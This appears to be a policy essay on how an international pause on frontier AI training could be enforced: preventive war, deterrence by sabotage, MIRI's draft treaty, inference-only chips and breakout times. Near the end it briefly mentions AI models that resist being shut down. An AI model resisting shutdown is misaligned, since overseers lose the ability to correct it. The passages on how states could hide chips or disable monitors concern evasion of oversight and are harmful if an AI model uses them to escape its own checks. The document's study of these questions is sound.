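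The second answer explains most preventive attacks. Suppose a declining state and its rising rival dispute things worth 20 this year and 80 over all later years. If the declining state fights now, it expects to win 60 of the total and lose 15 in the war, leaving it with 45. If it waits, its rival's growing strength will leave it only a tenth of the later 80, or 8. Even if the rival concedes everything in dispute this year, the declining state gets only 28, so it prefers to fight. The rival would gladly promise it more of the later 80, but could break that promise once it was strong enough.

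Robert Powell generalised this in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). For war to break out, the shift in power has to be large and fast compared with what the rising state can hand over in the meantime. If the declining state in the example expected to keep 40% of the later 80, it could get 52 by waiting and would accept a deal. It would also accept the original 28 if war cost 40 instead of 15. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, which makes preventive attacks less attractive, while a sudden jump to superintelligence would make them more attractive.

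Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot commit not to use AI to dominate. Delaney suggests the United States might try to make this commitment by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint. China would also have to check that the training had worked and that no unrestricted copy existed, which inspectors do not know how to do.

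A pause instead prevents the shift in power, so nobody has to trust the winner's good intentions, though the members have to trust each other not to cheat. In "Known Unknowns" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed states that can choose whether to build up their power. If a rival can see the build-up and would find an attack worthwhile, the threat of attack deters the build-up and no war occurs. War becomes possible when the rival cannot tell whether the build-up is happening. Better inspections would therefore make an attack less likely as well as easier to justify.

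In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would shift power enough to justify a preventive attack. He argues that even a perfect missile defence would not end the danger of nuclear retaliation, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He also argues that for anyone who believes AI would have unlimited powers, deterring a rival is not enough, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, including at home, because no government could be trusted with the result.

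On this view, the enforcer's estimate of the probability of defeat should be well below 37.5%, at least against a state with well-protected nuclear forces. But Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are right.

### Raising the risk without choosing war

No sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over a training run. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how such a leader could still make a believable nuclear threat, by taking steps that make war more likely and that neither side fully controls. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two people are roped together near the edge of a cliff, one can threaten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip and pull the other over.

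An enforcer might begin with a cyberattack, move bombers to forward bases, and then destroy an empty substation. Each step would add perhaps one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. The defector values its project at 72 and would accept a risk of up to about 7% to keep it. An enforcer certain that it will be defeated if the project continues stands to lose 90 and would accept about 9%, so it should outlast the defector. An enforcer that sees only a 10% chance of defeat would give up before the risk reached 1%.

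This makes the threat more believable because the enforcer never has to choose a catastrophe outright, but it also means that some confrontations will end in one. If each side is waiting for the other to back down when the risk of nuclear war reaches 7%, about one such crisis in fourteen would lead to war before either did. The defector can use the same tactic by putting its own forces on alert when the first cyberattack arrives.

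### Why the United States let China build the bomb

American officials faced a simpler version of this decision in 1963 and 1964, when they expected China to test its first nuclear weapon soon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified papers in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000/01).

President Kennedy was alarmed by China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to stop it, escalating from diplomatic pressure through sabotage and a blockade to air strikes, including one with a tactical nuclear weapon. In July, Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September, American officials discussed with Taiwan's Chiang Ching-kuo whether commandos could reach the Chinese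 sites by air.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power very little, because American forces would remain far stronger and China would be cautious about using it. American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. Even a successful attack would probably delay the programme by only four or five years, and it would do serious political damage to the United States. He concluded in April 1964 that the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify the risks of an attack.

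President Lyndon Johnson met his senior advisers on 15 September 1964. They decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but agreed to reconsider attacking its nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason. They also decided to sound out Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have hit the wrong plant.

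The United States did not attack China's nuclear program in 1964, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. That makes a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state harder to believe. However, the restraint fits the decision tree quite well, because American planners did not think a Chinese bomb meant defeat. The case is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it believed it had months left before it lost its independence. Johnson also had other reasons to avoid a crisis, including the presidential election in November and the growing war in Vietnam.

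A Soviet threat against China in 1969 had an effect. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island that March, when China had a few nuclear weapons but little means of delivering them. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders, who had been refusing border talks, agreed to hold them, and in October they moved many senior officials out of Beijing. They evidently thought an attack was possible. But Moscow had a large army near the border to back up the threat, and it was asking for talks, a much smaller concession than giving up the bomb.

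The advisers' exception for a war already under way may be the most relevant part of the 1964 decision. Delaney similarly thinks that Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A defector would then have to fear that its rivals might use an unrelated crisis to destroy its project.

### The attacker can be deterred too

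Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think the biggest problem with mutual assured AI malfunction is that the threat is weak. An attack on a rival's AI project might bring a severe response, so the rival can deter it. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which by their summary said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. The Biden administration kept this option open. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that its 2022 review refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do comparable damage. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

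They also doubt that training an AI model will soon look like an act of war. Governments regard it as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. A leader would need great confidence in a theory about superintelligence to reverse that judgement. The defector may also have heard such warnings before. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

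*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND, reached a similar conclusion about credibility. In Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Enforcing a pause would probably require hitting fewer targets, since even the strike model's attack on a whole country involved only several dozen sites. The objection is much stronger if the defector is the United States, because China is poorly placed to strike it.

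In another RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) looked at preventive attack more generally, working through three scenarios for how pressure to attack might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one.

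If they are right, a defector that had finished its system might attack a rival to keep its lead, but the states it had overtaken would probably not have attacked in time to stop it. This judgement is about war, so it doesn't rule out quieter sabotage. It also concerns an open race, in which no state has broken an agreement. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that striking a rival out of fear is really different from acting against a state that has broken defined standards. He thinks graded responses with specified triggers make enforcement more credible. An agreement that authorised the use of force could set out the standards, the responses and their triggers.

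### Striking early, hiding and racing ahead

A threat that the defector only half believes may be worse than no threat, because it gives both sides reasons to act before the threat takes full effect.

The enforcer is under pressure to strike early, while an attack can still do the most damage and before the defector has AI that can defend the project or help it retaliate. Acting in haste makes the enforcer more likely to attack an innocent state by mistake. Rehman and colleagues imagined each side watching the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

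The defector can respond by hiding its project or protecting it better. Suppose that burying and dispersing its chips gives the project a 50% chance of surviving an attack and finishing, instead of 10%. An attack is then worthwhile for the enforcer only if it thinks defeat is at least 75% likely, twice the previous threshold. The defector would continue even if it were sure the enforcer would attack, because its project would still be worth 40 afterward, more than the 30 it would lose from the attack.

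A threatened state can also make an attack more dangerous for the attacker. Mueller mentions that a state can strengthen a threat of retaliation by placing likely targets near civilians, the opposite of what MAIM's supporters recommend. If this raised the risk of nuclear war from 2% to 6%, the enforcer would attack the original, unprotected project only if it thought defeat at least 87.5% likely. Wildeford and Delaney describe a full American strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation in advance, protects its projects and makes their progress hard to judge. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

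Finally, the defector can try to reach superintelligence before the enforcer attacks. Mazarr points out that a state which succeeds may be able to prevent the attack altogether. If the enforcer's missiles or cyberweapons will not be ready for six months, a defector that needs only four months to reach superintelligence has reason to start now. Announcing that the members are preparing such weapons could therefore bring forward the violation they are meant to deter. The members would do better to have the weapons ready before the pause begins.

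Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous even without MAIM. That holds for the dangers that come from fear and poor intelligence. It is less true of hardening, because a state would have much less reason to pay to harden its data centres if nobody were threatening them.

### Small attacks and frightened leaders

Defenders of MAIM do not expect an enforcer to begin with missiles. Governments already hack each other's networks, and none has responded with nuclear weapons. Mueller accepts that attacks below some level must carry little or no risk of a nuclear reply, though neither side knows exactly where that level is. He adds that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even one that will probably fail.

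A threat of anonymous sabotage is therefore much more believable. Suppose the enforcer loses only 2 to reprisals, and the sabotage carries a 0.1% risk of nuclear war and cuts the project's chance of finishing from 90% to 60%. The enforcer should go ahead if it thinks defeat is more than 10% likely, compared with 37.5% for the open attack.

However, the defector should also go ahead. A 60% chance of finishing is worth 48 to it, or 45 after subtracting 3 for damage and risk. The sabotage it can expect is therefore not enough to deter it. An attack would be enough, but the defector may not expect one. To stop it, the members would have to add a separate penalty of at least 45, or repeat the sabotage until its chance of finishing was much lower.

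In reply to Wildeford and Delaney, one of MAIM's defenders suggested stealing a rival's model weights, an even milder step. Theft counts as a sort of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries, even though it destroys nothing, and it would probably provoke less anger than a missile. Under a pause, however, it would leave two governments holding the forbidden system, and the thief would then need to be persuaded to delete its copy.

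Small attacks can show that the enforcer is serious. Delaney thinks that if an American government took the first warning for a bluff, China could convince it otherwise by escalating step by step. But if a state never goes beyond minor sabotage, its rival may conclude that it never will. The defector would learn the most about the enforcer's resolve from the first step that clearly risked serious retaliation, and the enforcer might delay that step too long.

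The other main defence of MAIM is that leaders who fear for their country's survival will accept terrible risks. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States out of desperation and lost disastrously. Japan's leaders knew they were taking on a far larger economy, but an American oil embargo was slowly crippling their armed forces, and they thought waiting would be worse. A Chinese government facing certain defeat in AI might also think waiting would be worse.

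The example of Japan in 1941 supports the claim that desperate states attack, but it also shows how hard it is for them to deter anyone beforehand. That November, Stanley Hornbeck, one of the State Department's most senior experts on Asia, dismissed the idea that a country would go to war out of desperation. The embargo continued, and Japan attacked the following month. A defector's officials may be just as slow to see how frightened their rival has become, particularly if they believe their own assurances that the new system will threaten nobody.

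Chinese leaders may also see alternatives to war that Japan's leaders did not. Mueller thinks they might be content to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and use the technology better, and that they might doubt Washington could control a system built by a private company. Copying would be unlikely to work if an American defector kept its new models secret, but a government looking for a reason to avoid war could still rely on it.

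### Whether anonymous sabotage can deter

The secrecy that makes sabotage safe for the enforcer also makes it a poor threat. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that "one more step and I shoot" works only with an assurance that stopping will prevent the shot. A defector whose training runs keep failing for unknown reasons has received no such assurance and may not even know it is under attack. If it does suspect sabotage, it does not know whether stopping the forbidden run would end the failures, so it may improve its security instead.

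Anonymous sabotage can still deter by denial, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, because a government that expects most large training runs to fail has less reason to start one. But the government must expect failure before it decides whether to start, and successful secret sabotage leaves little evidence to support that expectation.

Revealing a cyberweapon to threaten a rival would let the rival fix the weakness the weapon exploits, which Bahrami and colleagues call the "signaling paradox". A nuclear missile, by contrast, remains dangerous after everyone has seen it. The US Defense Department conceded in 2023 that cyberweapons held in reserve or used alone deter very little. Bahrami and colleagues believe that AI will change this by finding new weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. If so, an enforcer could reveal one weapon and still have many others.

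Anonymity also increases the risk of punishing the wrong state. Russia has its own reasons to sabotage American projects, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods. If the United States received a public threat from China and then lost a data centre to Russian hackers, it would probably blame China.

A state can escape part of this dilemma by letting the target know who was responsible while denying it in public. Israel did something similar after bombing Syria's reactor in 2007. President Bashar al-Assad knew who had done it, but Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, which allowed him to avoid a retaliation that his public might otherwise have expected.

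An enforcer could likewise privately message the defector's leaders, naming the hidden site and promising that the failures would stop when inspectors were allowed in. The defector could then give way without admitting it had been coerced. But the enforcer would lose less reputation by failing to follow through, and a suspicious defector would notice that. The defector would also learn that its site had been found, and could start moving its chips that night.

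## Agreements that make defection slow and let members stop it

A threat of attack deters only a defector that believes it. An agreement that controls the chips can depend less on that belief, because a violation takes longer and is more likely to fail however other members respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes monitoring existing AI chips and letting members use force against a violator as a last resort. A group of academics proposes gradually replacing those chips with ones that cannot practically train new models.

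### Limits on training, research and chips

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is far below what leading companies now use. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than an H100 and ran at 40% of maximum speed, the run would have used at least 4 × 10²⁶ operations, 400 times the limit.

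MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

A low limit also lengthens breakout time. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that each new model helps researchers build the next one faster. A defector that starts 80% of the way to dangerous capabilities would therefore cover the last 20% faster than the previous 20%. However, the MIRI draft keeps current AI in use, so a defector could start with the best existing model and would have less progress to make than the gap between the limit and Astra suggests.

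The limits on training fit the rule that members must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40% of maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations but about five years to reach 10²⁴. One unregistered cluster could therefore evade the monitoring requirement quite easily but could not get far past the upper limit.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this ban mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher also considers using software to scan people's conversations with AI models for signs of forbidden research. Running a model takes few chips, so members could rely on this scanning only if it covered nearly every cluster able to run a capable model.

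An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI wants to keep the council small because it would have to change the rules quickly as training methods improved.

### Sanctions first, force last

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries a related draft treaty. Article XII lets a member act when it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The member should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

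If these fail, the member may take "protective actions" that are necessary and proportionate. It could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy them with a military strike. It may also act against projects in countries that never joined the treaty. The member may not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government, and it should limit harm to civilians where practical.

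The attacking member must also publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It must stop if inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended, if the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or if the attacking member decides that the threat has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

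Article XII lets governments skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". With a breakout time of four months, nearly every violation would be time-sensitive. The article also lets a member act on what another state "imminently intends" to do, which brings back some of the guesswork that a registration rule removes.

### What a treaty adds to a threat of sabotage

A government following MAIM could take all of these protective actions without a treaty. But it would first have to decide that a rival's project had become a bid for dominance, and then persuade its allies. Under a treaty, it could point to an unregistered cluster or an unapproved training run. Inspectors from several countries would have seen the same records, so a neutral government would need less time to decide.

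Monitoring also gives earlier warning. To use registered chips for a forbidden run, a defector has to deceive the monitors or remove them. If it removes them, the other members know the same day and could take the first steps of Article XII before the run had achieved much. MAIM provides no such warning unless its members also agree on inspections.

Anonymous sabotage leaves the target unsure whether stopping would end the attacks, whereas a defector that had read the public statement would know what it had to do to end them. However, an enforcer that announces its sabotage gives up deniability, and a government that might have quietly ignored a failed training run may feel obliged to answer a public attack.

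Allies could make the threat of attack more believable by sharing the expected losses. If a broad coalition halved the losses the enforcer in the earlier example expected from reprisals, lost trade and the risk of nuclear war, the enforcer would find an attack worthwhile once it thought defeat was about 19% likely, instead of 37.5%. The members' promise not to retaliate would help less, because a state that has broken the training limit may break that promise too.

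### Whether the force would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, usually citing a formula from the 1840s under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that is months from finishing is not an armed attack, and it hardly meets the test for an imminent one.

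The draft treaty claims that Article 51 covers it anyway, because threats from superintelligence would be so large and fast. The Security Council rejected a similar claim in 1981, when Israel said it had bombed Osirak in self-defence. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Some governments have since argued for a broader right to strike early, but most have not accepted it.

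Members cannot solve this by agreeing among themselves that protective actions are not aggression, because the Charter takes priority over any other treaty under Article 103. A treaty also cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, so a non-member that trained a large model would not be violating anything. The case for attacking that state would depend entirely on the disputed reading of self-defence.

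For members, a better argument is that they consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the organisation intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But that treaty requires a collective decision, whereas Article XII lets one state act alone. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can give such consent permanently, and a defector would say it had withdrawn its consent.

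Sabotage that falls short of force is easier to justify, and a treaty would strengthen the legal case for it. When a state breaks an international obligation, the states it has injured may take countermeasures, meaning proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to bring it back into compliance. Without a treaty, training a powerful model breaks no obligation, so sabotaging the training is probably unlawful. Under a pause agreement, hacking a forbidden training run might qualify as a countermeasure, though lawyers dispute when hacking amounts to force.

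The Security Council could remove the legal problem by authorising force. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a project in a smaller country, they would have a good chance of getting such a resolution, provided Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. A resolution against the United States or China would have no chance, because each could veto it. A government that believed its survival was at stake might attack illegally, but it would find fewer allies, and allies are one of the treaty's main advantages.

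### Misuse by a powerful member

Under Article XII, the state that wants to attack judges the evidence, decides whether the matter is urgent and can decide when to stop. The review comes later. A member could bomb a rival's data centre for ordinary military reasons and claim to be preventing superintelligence.

The rule against using protective actions for other purposes may not prevent this. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus. Each reserved the right to act alone if necessary, but only to restore the agreed constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek military government, then occupied the north of the island, where its troops remain.

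Members could reduce the risk by requiring a finding from the inspectors before anyone destroyed property or killed people, and by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote. They could allow reversible steps, such as disconnecting suspect chips, before the inspectors reported. A vote might take two weeks of a four-month breakout, but a forbidden run would make no progress in that time if its chips were already disconnected. Members could disconnect chips only at sites they could still reach.

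### When the violator is the United States or China

The United States and China both sit on the Executive Council, so if either broke the treaty, it would help review any protective action against it. Article XII partly avoids this problem by letting a member act without the council's permission. The country that broke the treaty couldn't veto the response, though it could still make the review meaningless.

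A treaty also does not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation. Chinese leaders who doubted an American threat to attack would probably still doubt it after both countries signed Article XII. The treaty would therefore have to restrain the United States and China mostly by controlling chips, but most of those chips would be on the two countries' own territory, where either could seize them if it withdrew.

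Members could make withdrawal less useful by spreading the chips across several countries, so that a defector could seize only part of the stock. The United States would have to move far more chips than China and would give up much of its advantage. A simpler solution would be to make seized chips useless for training.

### Building the pause into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint ran in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models. Once enough of these were available, members would phase out the old chips.

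The plan works because training a model involves more than running it. During training, chips repeatedly run the model, calculate how each of its weights should change to improve the answer, and make those changes. Running a finished model requires only the first step. According to Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who spoke to Nautilus with Fithian, an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Designers could also make the chip block any model that had not passed safety standards.

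Some chips already come close to this. Taalas, a Canadian company that AMD has agreed to buy, builds the weights of one model permanently into the silicon. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that this makes the chips faster and cheaper to run, but customers have to replace them to run a different model. Analysts therefore expect limited demand. Under a pause, the best model would stay the same for years, so this disadvantage would matter much less.

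More flexible inference chips would be a weaker barrier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, can probably be used for training without much effort. The paper rates suitable chips as moderately feasible and gives a timeline of one to four years.

During those years the old chips would still be in use, so members would need the sort of monitoring MIRI proposes. They could therefore build the hardwired pause alongside a monitored pause that was already in force. Elizabeth Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against relying mostly on checks that chips are only running approved models. Checking training itself is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

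Eichengreen and his co-authors would also allow a little training in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use the old chips for declared projects. If the United States or China defected, it would first seize any preserve on its own territory, so members would do better to put the preserves in other countries.

The main advantage of a hardwired pause is that it would delay a great power that withdrew. Even if the government took over every data centre in the country, it would find few chips able to train a frontier model. It would have to make or buy new ones before it could begin, and other governments could see it trying to get them.

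### How suppliers could slow a defector

A defector would struggle to replace its training chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. ASML buys its mirrors only from the German company Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that training chips use, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the process that joins memory and processor. They think that members could halt chip production if necessary, and that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

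These suppliers give the members more control over China than over the United States. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. He believes suppliers could greatly slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, though imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree.

China, however, already makes some of its own AI chips, and its factories would keep running during a pause to make inference-only chips. If it withdrew, it could return to its old designs. Each batch usually takes about three months to make, and China would need many batches to reach 100,000 chips, so its breakout time would probably be more than a year. The United States also has advanced factories, and it supplies some of the components that would be withheld from a defector.

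These controls may weaken during a long pause. *The Closing Window* warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if more companies learned to make them, or if someone found a way to make them without huge factories, a possibility the paper calls speculative. It is quite likely that more companies will learn to make them, because China is spending heavily to replace foreign suppliers. China might spend less if the agreement guaranteed it a supply of inference-only chips, but after years of American export controls it would be unlikely to rely on that guarantee alone.

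### Whether the pause could last ten years

Eichengreen and his co-authors say that a hardwired pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. An invented example shows how much that rate matters. Suppose that a dangerous model would take a year to train on 100,000 chips when the pause begins, and that a defector has 100,000 chips. The table shows the defector's breakout time ten years later.

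| Training becomes twice as efficient every | All old chips kept | 90% retired | 99% retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 9 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 2 years | 11 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 months | 21 months | 18 years |

In an earlier example, the members took five months to notice a violation and agree on a response. Only the three slowest breakouts in the table would give them that long. Retiring nine in ten chips would give them enough time if efficiency doubles every four years, but if it doubles every two years, they would have to retire nearly all of them.

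Efficiency has recently risen faster than in any row of the table. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A pause would slow this progress considerably, since researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs. But approved models running on inference-only chips could help look for better methods, so a hardwired pause would still need restrictions on research. Holliday argues that AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on such chips. That is probably right, but they could still find ideas that a defector could use on hidden chips.

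Retiring 99% of the chips would be difficult. Fithian is optimistic about finding them, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. That is a good argument for companies, but a government planning to defect would not have to file tax returns. Even after a thorough search, about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips might remain untraced. The op-ed accepts that countries might not sustain a pause unless the census of existing chips is complete enough.

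A defector would also have trouble using a large hidden stock of chips. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and a site of that size is hard to conceal. This protection is strongest in the early years of the pause, because as training methods improve, a defector needs fewer chips and can fit them into a smaller building.

A decade-long delay is plausible only if members find nearly all the old chips and greatly slow research. Otherwise, a few years seems more realistic, though that would still be much longer than most delays that sabotage or strikes could cause.

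Phasing out old chips would also help after the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. If both countries expected this, they might prepare for a race in the agreement's last year and start it early. With few training chips left, neither could advance very fast at first.

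The op-ed also argues that governments would keep the agreement because they are in a "repeated game", in which a government that cheats today loses years of future cooperation. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 3 each year if both sides comply, 4 if only the other side complies, and 2 if neither does. If one violation ended cooperation forever, a state that cheated would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. It would comply if it valued each year at least half as much as the year before.

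That reasoning assumes that there will be a next year in which to punish the cheat. A state that expected to win outright could ignore the threat of punishment. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly concludes that an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a cheat would need at least as long to build a decisive lead as the other side needs to respond. The op-ed's argument is therefore strongest under a hardwired pause that is working well, and it adds little once a state can break out quickly.

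### Whether arms control suits AI

Some critics think that no treaty of this kind could work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a protein in the evening, with no visible change. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing.)

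This is a good objection to a treaty banning harmful uses of AI, but a weaker one to a treaty on training, because inspectors would count chips and training runs and would not need to know how anyone later used the models. Dodge and Hochberg anticipate this reply and argue that computing time is not suited to inspections or ceilings either. Yet they want the United States to enforce strict controls on chips, cloud services and even the chips "already in the wild", which would require tracking the same hardware.

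They also report that present controls work badly. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. This evidence counts against their own policy about as much as against a treaty. A treaty might work better because it would require China to let inspectors into its factories and data centres, whereas under export controls China has good reason to help the smugglers.

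Dodge and Hochberg's argument about unequal compliance is harder to answer. They write that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Inspectors could catch some violations at large data centres, but they would have little chance of catching them in small research teams, which both proposals need to restrict. Dodge and Hochberg also point out that the victors of the First World War knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Article XII sets out what members may do about a violation, but they could still decide not to act.

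Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China the technology and go as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's industrial chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. If so, between a quarter and a half of that leverage would remain after ten years, which is also a problem for a hardwired pause. But they would use the leverage to win a race, which offers no protection against losing control of the AI it produces, although they describe AI models that resist being shut down.

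### Reasons to stay in

An agreement can also discourage defection by raising U, the value of continuing to comply. Inspections raise U by reducing the fear that a rival is cheating, and members can raise it further by providing benefits that a defector would lose. The table below uses the earlier figures, with members catching and punishing four violations in five.

| What complying offers | Penalty needed if the project has a 10% chance | Penalty needed if it has a 50% chance |
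|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's hidden project (U = −40) | 15 | 75 |
| Confidence that the rival complies (U = 0) | 10 | 50 |
| The same confidence, plus benefits worth 10 (U = 10) | None | 38 |

Benefits can replace penalties only when the project is likely to fail. A secret defector would also keep the benefits until someone caught it, which lowers its expected loss from 10 to 8. That only just cancels the value of an attempt with a 10% chance of success.

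AI Frontiers proposes stationing inspectors inside the leading AI companies, which would help each side trust the other. American and Chinese inspectors could read, but not change, staff messages and work logs. They would also see many commercial and military secrets, so a government might admit them only once it had decided it wanted a pause.

Holliday and Fithian assume that both governments want to pause if they can be sure the other is pausing. Inspections give such governments the assurance they need. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that mutual restraint benefits both countries in its model, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing how much control each would have. Neither argument applies to a government that wants to dominate.

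MIRI suggests attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under a hardwired pause, countries without leading AI companies could receive inference-only chips and approved models for their hospitals and factories. This would appeal most to smaller states, which could not build such models anyway. The op-ed warns that the companies owning the approved models might become privileged monopolists, so members would probably have to regulate the prices those companies charge.

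Sharing technology has helped states cheat before. Dodge and Hochberg mention Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An inference-only chip is safer to share than a reactor if nobody can convert it to training. A country with access to a model could still use the model's answers to train its own, but it would need other chips to do so.

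### A power that refuses second place

China would be a reluctant member of any pause that kept it permanently behind. MIRI's limit applies equally to new training in China and the United States, and the two countries would have equal seats on the first Executive Council. MIRI lists the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of its plan, but American companies would still own the better existing models and most of the chips. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, and a hardwired pause might preserve the gap in computing power for years.

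A lagging power may accept such terms and later reject them, as Japan did with the naval treaty signed in Washington in 1922. The treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted partly because the United States could have outbuilt it in an open race, and because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. Japanese nationalists came to see the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

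The United States could offer China similar compensation. It could license its best approved models to Chinese users, or let China have a larger share of new inference-only chips until the gap had narrowed. Neither would directly help a Chinese defector train a model. Both would be hard to win support for in Washington, where many share Dodge and Hochberg's view that China wants AI agreements to slow the leader and cheat. If they are right about China's motive, though, persuading China to sign should be fairly easy, and the difficulty would be getting it to comply.

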